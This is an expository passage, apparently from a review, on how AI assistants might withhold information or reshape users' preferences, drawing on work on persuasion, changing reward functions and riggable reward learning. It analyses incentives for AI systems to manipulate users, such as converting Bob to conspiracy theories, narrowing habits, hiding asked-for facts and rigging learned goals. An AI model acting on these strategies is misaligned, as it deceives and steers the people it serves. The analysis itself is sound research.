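The shopper takes the list at face value, as many people would. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study how much this matters when an algorithm that shares the user's goals picks a few facts to show her. A "sophisticated" reader considers why the algorithm chose those facts, and a "naive" reader doesn't. A policy designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. In data on about 1,500 homes, showing a naive reader ten facts chosen separately for each home worked better than showing all 43, because a true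 fact can push an estimate in the wrong direction. The case for full disclosure is therefore weaker for people who draw poor inferences, even if nobody wants to mislead them.

### If she is still finding out what she likes

Emmons and colleagues assume that the person knows θ and that it never changes. Their theorem about policies doesn't depend on these assumptions. If a modeller treats the person's taste as a part of the world that neither player has seen, an optimal pair of policies without policy-level interference will still exist. But in that pair, the person tries things in order to learn from them, which short-sighted people don't do.

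The three reasons also change if the woman choosing a computer has never used a graphics machine. A message channel doesn't help much, because she can't answer the assistant's question. The disguise becomes harmful, because she may run her job on a general-purpose computer, believe she has tried a graphics machine, and learn the wrong lesson about what suits her. Hiding a product also does more damage, because she never finds out whether the assistant was right about it.

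The assistant also has a new reason to withhold information. Over ten weeks, trying climbing once is worth 80p + 45(1 − p) to her, compared with 50 for swimming throughout, so she should try it if p is above 1/7. If she thinks only about this week, she won't try it unless p is at least 0.625. When p is between these values, an assistant that cares about all ten weeks wants her to climb, but an accurate report of p won't persuade her.

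### Sending some people to explore for others

Economists and computer scientists study a similar conflict between one person and those who come after her. Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced the problem, now called incentivised exploration, in 2014. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) restates their model. People arrive one at a time, make one choice each and leave. A planner sees every choice and its result, and privately recommends an option to each new arrival. Each person wants the best result for herself, so she follows the recommendation only if it is her best choice given what she knows, including the planner's policy.

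Telling everyone everything can leave the better option untried. For example, a town might have a new pool, worth 3 or 6 to every visitor with equal odds, and a climbing wall, worth 0 or 8 with equal odds. The pool is better on average (4.5 against 4), so the first visitor swims. If the pool turns out to be worth 3 and the planner tells the second visitor, that visitor climbs. If it is worth 6, nobody ever tries the wall, although half the time the wall is worth 8. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, proves a general version of this result. With rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that fully informed, short-sighted people never try the option with the lower prior average is at least the difference between the two prior averages.

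The planner can do better by revealing less. It tells the second visitor to climb whenever the pool is worth 3, and half the time when it is worth 6. When she hears "climb", she infers that the pool is worth (0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 6) / 0.75 = 4 on average, the same as the wall. (If the planner said "climb" slightly less often when the pool is worth 6, she would strictly prefer the wall.) She climbs 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. If nobody has climbed yet, the planner sends the third visitor, who can't tell whether she is exploring or benefiting from the second visitor's discovery. Slivkins calls this technique "hidden persuasion".

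| | Planner reveals everything | Planner only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Second visitor's average | 5 | 4.5 |
| Third visitor's average | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| Each later visitor's average | 5.75 | 6.25 |

By the fifth visitor, the gains exceed the losses. The second visitor bears most of the losses, though she does no worse than she would have with no planner.

This works because the planner knows something that each visitor doesn't. If the pool could never be worth less than 4, a visitor would have no reason to believe a recommendation to climb. The method also fails when people have heard how earlier visitors fared. In an example from Chakarov and colleagues, each person has an even chance of having privately seen the whole history. If the first option has turned out better than the second is expected to be, anyone who knows this will refuse to explore, and the planner can't tell who knows.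 The planner then can't learn about the second option through any policy of recommendations that everyone will follow. Chakarov and colleagues show that the planner can still succeed in this example with other kinds of messages, but that in some other cases no messages work.

A single person learning about her own tastes is always in this position, since she remembers all her earlier results. The robot in the assistive bandit knows even less than she does, because it never sees the rewards. Such an assistant has nothing to withhold, so at even odds no recommendation can get her to climb.

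An assistant can persuade her only if it has evidence from elsewhere, such as how people like her took to climbing. With a prediction that is right 80 per cent of the time, it might report p as 0.8 or 0.2. If it reports p accurately, she climbs only at 0.8 and averages 61.5 over the ten weeks. If it withholds p and recommends climbing in every 0.8 case and 41 per cent of the 0.2 cases, she averages 61.9. If she understood that a trial has later benefits, she would climb at either value and average 62.5. Explaining the value of a trial therefore gains her 1 over accurate reporting alone, compared with 0.4 for withholding p.

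### People who discount advice or learn how far to trust it

Chen and Lin list what the classic theory requires the receiver to know, including the correct prior, the sender's rule for what to disclose and her own utility function. Someone who doesn't know her tastes can still meet the last condition if her taste is the unknown state and she knows how much each option would be worth to her under each possible taste. She is less likely to know the assistant's rule for deciding what to tell her.

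Making small mistakes doesn't protect her much. When the gym makes her exactly indifferent, the slightest mistake could keep her at home. The gym can guard against this by recommending climbing in 50 per cent of the bad cases instead of 60. A recommended week is then worth 5.33 to her, and she still climbs 75 per cent of the time. Chen and Lin prove that a sender can usually get almost its full payoff by making this kind of adjustment.

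They also consider a receiver who learns by trial and error how to respond to each message. A sender can do almost as well against her as against a perfect reasoner, and in at least one example much better. She is learning how useful the advice is rather than what she likes, but a newcomer using a new app has to learn both at once.

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study someone who gives messages too little weight. If the prior is μ and a perfect reasoner would move to ν, she moves only to (1 − α)μ + αν. To bring her from 0.5 to 0.625, the gym's recommendation has to justify a belief of 0.5 + 0.125/α, so the more sceptical she is, the more honest the gym has to be:

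| Weight she gives to messages (α) | Bad cases in which the gym recommends climbing | How often she climbs | Her average for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 5.67 |
| 0.25 | none | 50% | 6.5 |
| below 0.25 | makes no difference | never | 5 |

She does better if she is moderately sceptical than if she reasons perfectly, as long as the gym knows she is sceptical. But if she is too sceptical, she ignores even true information.

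The gym may not know α, but it can learn it from what she does. Pan and colleagues' method starts with cautious messages and dilutes them in small steps, because an exaggerated message may lose her visit altogether, while an overcautious one loses the gym little. Over T rounds, the gym's total loss from not knowing α grows only as log log T. With α at 0.5, her average falls from 6.5 to about 5.67 as the gym learns how much she will believe. Pan and colleagues report that, for this kind of bias, persuasion never leaves her worse off than she would be with no messages.

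*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) studies a receiver who chooses by the noisily optimal rule. If the sender cares only about what the receiver does and not about the state, its best scheme reveals less to a more rational receiver. A perfectly rational receiver accepts once the evidence makes accepting as good as refusing, but an error-prone one would still refuse half the time at that point, so the sender gains by giving her stronger evidence. A self-interested seller may therefore tell an error-prone customer more than a rational one, whereas the helpful assistant with the manual tells her less.

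### How much a misaligned assistant leaves her

If she interprets messages correctly, a sender with other goals can't make her worse off on average than silence would, because she could ignore it. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much better off she can be. In their model, the state is a list of n yes-or-no facts. She wants to guess as many as possible correctly, and the sender wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If she would get R₀ right on her own, then under any scheme that is best for the sender she gets at most

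(n + R₀) / 2.

This is halfway between her own score and a perfect one. She can always get at least half the facts right by herself, so the sender never improves her score by more than 50 per cent.

Suppose the facts are whether she would like each of ten hobbies, each with a 30 per cent chance of suiting her. Without a sender, she would guess that she dislikes them all and be right about seven on average. The limit is then 8.5. But if her tastes are independent, she gains nothing, because the gym-style sender recommends each hobby 60 per cent of the time and she is still right about seven on average. She can gain only if the facts are correlated, since a sender then can't always inflate each one separately. Yachbes and Tardos's best example has six facts and improves her score by about 26 per cent.

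These are upper bounds, so she may get much less. They also assume she knows the sender's rule, and nobody can guarantee that a real user will. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Collina and colleagues on a possible remedy, in which several AI systems with different biases compete to advise her. If her interests are close to some weighted mixture of the systems' interests, competition can serve her about as well as an aligned adviser would.

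The result is better for someone who explores too little. Over ten weeks, the all-knowing gym's advice is worth 63.5 to her, compared with 50 if she never climbs and 65 if she is told the truth. The gym only wants her to visit, but after one visit she knows whether she likes climbing. The gym helps her by accident, and only because she can go back to swimming after one bad week.

### Withholding things for her own good

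The ten-week example is about as favourable to withholding as a case can be, since the assistant shares her interests and sees further ahead. Even so, after a recommendation she might ask the obvious question of how likely she is to enjoy climbing. If the assistant says "20 per cent", she stays at the pool, so the scheme works only if the assistant refuses to answer. To achieve an average gain of 0.4, it would have to withhold a fact about her own life that she has asked for.

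The assistant may also be wrong to claim that it sees further than the person it helps. A woman who cares only about this week may be neglecting her future, or she may be exhausted and need a swim. The assistant would replace her judgement of how much next month matters with its own, and she would have no chance to disagree. If it explained that one dull evening could lead to nine good ones, she could weigh that herself.

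Withholding information is easier to defend when the information would be a burden. A summary with a link to the full manual gives most people what they need without keeping anything from those who want more. The assistant could show the compatible versions of a program first and the rest under a separate heading. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could tell users when they interfere with observations and let users override the interference. The disguised computer does not meet this standard because it shows her something false, and an assistant that admitted to the trick could have asked her instead.

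The town planner has a stronger case in one respect, since everyone from the fourth visitor on is better off. But the second visitor loses half a point for the benefit of strangers. In the model, she knows the policy and follows the advice anyway, so the planner could publish the policy. A real service could go further and ask for volunteers. Some people would gladly be the first to try a climbing wall, particularly if the service told them nobody had tried it yet.

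Someone learning her own tastes could make a similar agreement with her assistant. She might ask it to suggest something doubtful once a month without telling her the odds, much as people ask friends not to reveal the end of a film. The assistant would then be withholding p at her request, and she could change her mind and ask for it at any time.

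## Incentives to make preferences predictable or easy to satisfy

If a woman's taste for climbing is fixed, an assistant can change only what she knows about that taste. But a few weeks of climbing might also change the taste itself. An assistant that aims to satisfy her could then either look for what she likes or get her to like whatever is easiest to provide.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

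Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an AI system whose actions can change the person's θ. They call the model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of world states s;
- a set Θ of the values that θ can take;
- a set of actions a for the AI;
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the chance of each next state and each next θ;
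- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ.

Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's whole "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same event differently in different cognitive states.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his old self whenever the AI does nothing for a step. These are his rewards for one step:

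| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the AI evaluates each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, showing him the theories throughout scores −100 on the first step and 100 on every later one. Over H steps, the total is 100(H − 1) − 100, compared with 10H for doing nothing. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 against 0), but showing him the theories is better over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each additional step.

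An incentive to make preferences predictable or easy to satisfy is an influence incentive. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences, θ, develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition includes welcome influence, such as good teaching, and side effects that the AI gains nothing from. It also depends on what counts as "doing nothing", which is hard to define for a service that always has to show something.

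Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, they don't show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. The sum treats a point for one version of Bob as worth the same as a point for the other, and no current method of learning people's rewards can establish that. Bob also couldn't protect himself by reporting a bigger loss. To stop the AI over 100 steps, he would have to put the first loss at 8,900 or more, and his conspiracy-theorist self could then raise his own figures.

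### Scoring by earlier or later preferences

The AI could instead score all the steps by the preferences Bob had at the start, or by those he has at the end. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Preferences that score the steps | AI never influences him | AI always influences him |
|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Those he has at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Those he has at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

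Bob's original preferences protect him here only because the AI started interacting with him before he became a conspiracy theorist. If it had started afterwards, it would keep showing him the theories, and if he somehow stopped believing them, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

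Lock-in is a particular problem for someone who is still learning. Carroll and colleagues sketch a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person gets a bonus of θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1. If she starts out caring only about plates (θ = 0), a robot that scores outcomes by her initial preferences has an incentive to stop her from ever picking up an onion, because trying it might make her want to do something other than deliver plates.

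In the same game, a robot that scores each moment by her current preferences has the opposite incentive. A soup takes three onions and one plate, so each soup gives a bonus of 3 to someone who cares only about onions and 1 to someone who cares only about plates. The robot can block the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. After three onions, θ has risen from 0 to 0.875, which makes her easier to satisfy.

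An AI scored by a person's initial preferences may still change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An AI that optimizes for his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 by his later preferences.

Optimizing for Bob's final preferences gives the AI the most freedom, because it can ignore any objection he will have dropped by the end. Under this objective, it should convert him even if it has only one step, because he will afterwards score that step at 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge replies after reading them. This training can reward a chatbot for flattering its readers or hiding information from them.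 The comparison is loose, since one reply seldom changes what a person values, but it shows why approval after the fact is weak evidence that the influence was welcome.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about AIs that score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. It applies when there are two possible reward functions, the change from one to the other is permanent, and nothing happens at random. Suppose the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing her. Then, over a long enough horizon, every best policy changes her, because a gain repeated at every step eventually adds up to more than any one-off loss. For example, if changing her loses 1,000 and then gains 0.1 a step, the gains exceed the loss after 10,000 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he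 can change back, but there too a repeated gain can outweigh the one-off loss from changing him.

An AI that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone. More generally, a short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to work or pay off. But it also makes the AI ignore long-term harm. In another of the examples, clickbait gets a better response than news at first, then leaves the user disillusioned with everything the service recommends. An AI that plans one step at a time chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

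A longer horizon may solve that problem, but an AI that plans over months could discover how to make people addicted. The best policy can also switch back and forth between influencing someone and not as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, the AI can't influence the person within a single step. Influencing her is suboptimal for horizons of two to five steps, optimal for six to 15, and suboptimal again from 16 onwards. Designers therefore can't find a safe horizon without knowing what kinds of influence are possible and at which horizons each is optimal.

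### Eight objectives and a climbing wall

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. To see what they mean for someone who is learning, suppose a woman has ten weeks and swims once a week. She rates a week of swimming at 5 and a week of climbing at 4. If she went climbing once, she would rate it at 8 from then on, but she won't go unless her assistant books it. Since θ includes her beliefs, she counts as one version of herself before she climbs and another afterward. For each objective, the table shows what her assistant would do and what the AI would do with Bob over ten steps.

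| What the objective counts | Her assistant books | Bob's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | climbing (76 against 50) | influences him |
| Final preferences | climbing (80 against 50) | influences him |
| Initial preferences | swimming (50 against 40) | does nothing |
| Preferences the person would have had at each moment without the AI | swimming (50 against 40) | does nothing |
| Preferences at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | swimming | does nothing |
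| The current step only | swimming (5 against 4) | does nothing |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | depends on the version | depends on the version |
| Every version must do at least as well as under inaction | swimming | does nothing |

Six of the objectives treat the two cases alike, and so does the ban on altering how preferences develop. Any fixed rule that gets her to the wall also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so protecting Bob means keeping her in the pool. Only the designers' choice of a version can separate the cases, and that choice relies on a judgement from outside the model. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, to whom they give exactly the same rewards as Bob. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but she would be glad of the nudges once she had some energy. No formula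 that uses only the rewards can help Diana without also influencing Bob.

Judging the AI by the preferences a person would have developed without it avoids locking her into today's opinions, but the AI gets no credit for helping her learn anything she wouldn't have learned anyway. Forbidding the AI to alter how her preferences develop is stricter. It couldn't even arrange a trial, since a useful trial changes her opinion.

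The last objective in the table is the most cautious. Carroll and colleagues proposed it themselves and called it ParetoUD (for "unambiguous desirability"). A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person scores it at least as high as inaction. Among those policies, the AI must pick one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This would allow a change that every version welcomes. But the version of the woman who has never climbed rates even one visit followed by nine swims at 49, below the 50 she gives to swimming throughout, so she rules out the policies that would give her experience of climbing. Inaction always qualifies, and it is the only policy that does for her, Bob or Diana.

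Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between an AI that often does nothing and one that relies on contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They used tiny examples and picked the numbers themselves, so the examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows every version of the person and how she moves between them. A real assistant would have to learn this too, which makes their conclusion more worrying.

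### A narrower habit

An assistant can also gain by making a person easier to predict, even if she becomes no easier to please. Suppose a woman wants tea on a random half of mornings and coffee on the rest, and her assistant has to start the drink before she gets up. Whichever it makes, it is right half the time. If the assistant makes only tea for a month, she gets into the habit and wants tea on 90 per cent of mornings. By making tea, it is now right 90 per cent of the time, although getting the drink she wants pleases her only as much as before.

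The kitchen robot had an incentive to make its partner prefer onions in particular. This assistant has no incentive to steer her to one drink over the other, because a month of coffee would have served it equally well. If it steers half of its users to tea and half to coffee, total demand for each drink stays the same, so a company that looked only at totals would see no sign of influence.

The assistant also gives up nothing by narrowing her habit. While the habit forms, tea is right at least half the time, which is as good as any other guess. A short planning horizon therefore gives little protection. Even an assistant that doesn't plan ahead would choose tea every morning once she leaned slightly towards it, because tea would be its best guess, and this would strengthen the habit.

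It is less obvious that she is worse off, since over 100 mornings she gets the drink she wants about 90 times instead of 50. But tea every morning would have matched her original preferences only 50 times, so judged by those she has gained nothing, and she has lost her taste for variety. The assistant could also have asked her, when she got up, which drink she wanted, and been right every time. If waiting for the drink takes away a fraction c of its value, asking is worth 1 − c a morning, compared with about 0.9 for the narrowed habit. When c is above about 0.1, the assistant therefore does better by changing her preferences than by asking about them.

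In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply find what users like to click on, because a predictable user clicks more often on what she sees. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The Effective Altruism Forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes this passage and calls the claim bold and surprising, and the evidence for it is incomplete.

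*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that shifted simulated users' tastes in content. An ordinary algorithm can therefore find such a strategy if users respond as the simulated ones did, but the simulation was far smaller than a real recommendation system. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research in which recommenders narrowed what users saw and chose without making them more satisfied overall. That fits Russell's account, although it doesn't show that any part of the system was optimizing for predictability. Franklin (2022) argues in workshop slides that such changes are often unintended but still benefit a system's owners by making users more predictable.

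This incentive is especially risky for a person who is still learning what she wants. She is hard to predict because she keeps trying things, so an assistant rewarded for guessing correctly has an incentive to end her experiments early. The robot in the assistive bandit had no such incentive, because θ was fixed and a better-informed person was more useful to it.

### Learned or changed

The woman who has never climbed would raise her rating from 4 to 8 after one visit. She may have underestimated climbing, which would always have been worth 8 to her. In that case, ten weeks of climbing are worth 80 by her true θ, and ten weeks of swimming are worth 50. Since θ is the same before and after the visit, even ParetoUD lets her assistant book the climbing. But climbing may really have been worth 4 to her until the visit made her like it more. Then her objection before the visit rested on a real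 preference, and overruling it needs further justification.

Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call a change in a person's beliefs a change in her reward function. They suggest that an AI could score events as the person would if her beliefs were correct, so that it gains nothing by deceiving her. But they expect methods for learning people's rewards to keep confusing beliefs, moods and preferences, because no one knows how to separate them fully. Correct beliefs about the world are also easier to define than correct beliefs about one's own tastes, because a belief about a taste can be correct only if the taste already existed.

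The tea drinker may have learned during her month of tea that she likes good tea, or the tea may have become a habit. As with the woman who gave up sugar in her coffee, her choices alone may not show which. If both explanations predict the same rise from 50 to 90 per cent, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many mornings the assistant observes.

The two explanations can still call for opposite actions. If she learned to like tea by drinking it well made, coffee deserves the same trial. Say that good coffee is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 a cup to her, that a wanted cup of tea is worth 1, and that a week of coffee would settle the matter. If tea is only a habit, a week of coffee would break it, and the assistant would go back to being right half the time. Over the next 100 mornings, the average totals are:

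| What happened during the month of tea | Keep making tea | Try a week of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| She learned that she likes tea | 90 | about 142 |
| Tea became a habit | 90 | at most 50 |

The assistant should therefore broaden her experience if it models her as still learning what she wants, but keep her away from coffee if it models her tastes as changing and scores each morning by what she wants that morning.

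An assistant that assumes she is learning can mistake its own influence for her discovery. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that she has always loved tea or that she has always loved coffee, and gives them even odds. In both cases, it expects her to want the drink she loves on 90 per cent of mornings once she knows her own mind. In the ten mornings after the month of tea, she asks for tea nine times and coffee once. The odds that she has always loved tea are now 9⁸, or about 43 million, to one. If the assistant had made coffee for the month, it would have become equally sure that she had always loved coffee. Either way, it would attribute the rise in its success rate from 50 to 90 per cent to having helped her find out what she likes. DiscoverLLM's reward for newly discovered intents could likewise count preferences that the assistant created in real users as discoveries.

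Better methods for learning from people who are still learning what they want don't remove the problem if they assume that the person's reward function is fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, make this assumption, and a woman who slowly settles into a habit of choosing tea would look just like the kind of learner they assume.

An experiment could help show whether the assistant revealed a preference or created a habit. The assistant could make each user tea for one month and coffee for another, in random order, and then let them choose freely. If about the same share prefers tea after either order, the month of tea probably revealed something. If most people want whatever they drank last, it probably created a habit. The test isn't conclusive, because order can also affect people with fixed tastes. For example, a greedy learner may give up coffee after one bad cup. A real change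 of taste may also be permanent, and then it would no longer follow the latest drink.

The boundary may also be blurred. After choosing something, people often come to value it more and the rejected option less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens mostly when the preferences were weak or uncertain at the start, and that people seem to infer what they like partly from what they chose. People who are still learning what they want have such preferences, so those who most need help are also those whose tastes are easiest to shift. Franklin cites an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered participants' recorded answers, and the participants often changed their views to match. An assistant that tells a user she has discovered a preference for tea could similarly help to create that preference.

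Asking a person for consent helps most before her preferences change. An AI that defers to her won't take actions she objects to, but someone whom an AI has converted to a conspiracy theory would approve of that AI. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to drop the diet and order fast food. She may have learned that the diet didn't suit her, she may have lost her resolve, or the assistant may have spent the weeks in between calming her worries about her health because that made her easier to satisfy. Only the last would be a clear reason not to obey her, and Alice might not know which explanation is right either.

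### When an assistant can rig what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because the banker's goal is easier to achieve. What the child should make of the answer depends on how the parents would reply:

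- **Uninfluenceable.** The parents always agree, and the child doesn't know on what. Either parent's answer reveals the same fact, which the child can't alter.
- **Unriggable but influenceable.** Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but the choice may still decide the outcome.
- **Riggable.** The mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child picks a goal by picking a parent.

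In general, a process is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function R after a history h has the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where the sum is over the possible environments μ.

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function belongs to that environment. A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is rich enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions.

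One experiment compared two agents in a small grid world. Each agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each turn subtracted 0.1 from its reward. The mother's answer counted as correct. The ordinary agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it reached first, and gave each goal a weight of one half if it asked neither. The "counterfactual" agent pursued whichever goal the mother would have named.

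| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | take the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but they agree | ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

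In the first row, the agent already knew what the mother would say, but it had to hear her answer before the money would count in full. In the second row, it avoided learning by not asking. It knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, the money still counted for half of its full value of 10. The agent earned 4.9 by its own count but failed completely at the correct goal.

A riggable process can even lead an agent to act in a way that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse by all of them than some other policy would.

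These categories fit the tea drinker closely. If she has a fixed preference that she hasn't yet discovered, making her tea and coffee is like asking parents who agree. But if she comes to want whatever she drinks for a month, the assistant determines her preference by choosing the drink. The condition for an unriggable process suggests a way to check for this, because an assistant that is only learning can't know in advance which way its estimate will move on average. If its designers can predict that a month of tea will lead it to conclude that she loves tea, and a month of coffee that she loves coffee, then it is helping to create the preference it is supposed to learn.

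An agent can have an incentive to change preferences even when doing so leaves their average unchanged. In a chess example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can choose to have its goal reversed, so that it wants its opponent to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Similarly, an assistant that steers half of its users to tea and half to coffee leaves the average user's preference unchanged.

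Armstrong and colleagues propose fixing in advance what determines the agent's goal. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable in the same way, by choosing a default policy and having the agent pursue the goal it would have learned by following that policy.

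When a person is still learning what she wants, the preferences the assistant aims to satisfy depend on the default. If the default is "do nothing", the woman who has never climbed would still rate climbing at 4, so the assistant would leave her swimming. The designers could instead make the default a balanced trial, such as a month of each option in random order. The assistant would then aim to satisfy the preferences she would have after that trial, and it couldn't gain by showing her only the options that suit it. But the designers would have to decide which options to include and how long she should try each one, and the assistant would have to predict the result of any trial she didn't complete.

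Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that if people can modify what an agent is learning while it runs, the learning process will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must rigorously settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That doesn't suit a person who wants to correct her assistant as she finds out what she likes. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to change.

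### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran reply to Carroll and colleagues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and propose limiting it instead. Their model tracks the state of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs separately. It also separates what the AI does from how it presents information, which designers can control directly. The AI then tries to maximise her estimated well-being, using only policies that respect limits on how they may change her.

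One limit is on conflict between her preferences, such as between a craving and a long-term goal. The AI adds up a measure of this conflict over time, and the total must stay below a threshold. Another limit is on how much she regrets the whole process, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

Neither of these limits would protect Bob, a committed conspiracy theorist, because he may have no inner conflict and he approves of how he came to his beliefs. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs accurate, which would help him. But a cap on how far the AI may shift someone's preferences could also stop the woman from discovering climbing, unless the AI knows that she is learning. The AI can't get this from the separate record of beliefs, which covers her beliefs about the world but not about her own tastes. Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch,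 and designers would still have to choose every threshold.

A simpler rule would limit what the assistant does rather than how much she changes. Suppose that on one morning in ten, chosen at random, it had to make the drink it thinks she is less likely to want. If she really has learned that she prefers tea and wants it 90 per cent of the time, she would get the drink she wants on 82 mornings in 100 instead of 90. But she would keep some experience of coffee, and the assistant would have less control over her habit. One morning in ten may be too few to stop the habit from forming, but the assistant would see how she responds to coffee when it had no reason to think she wanted it.
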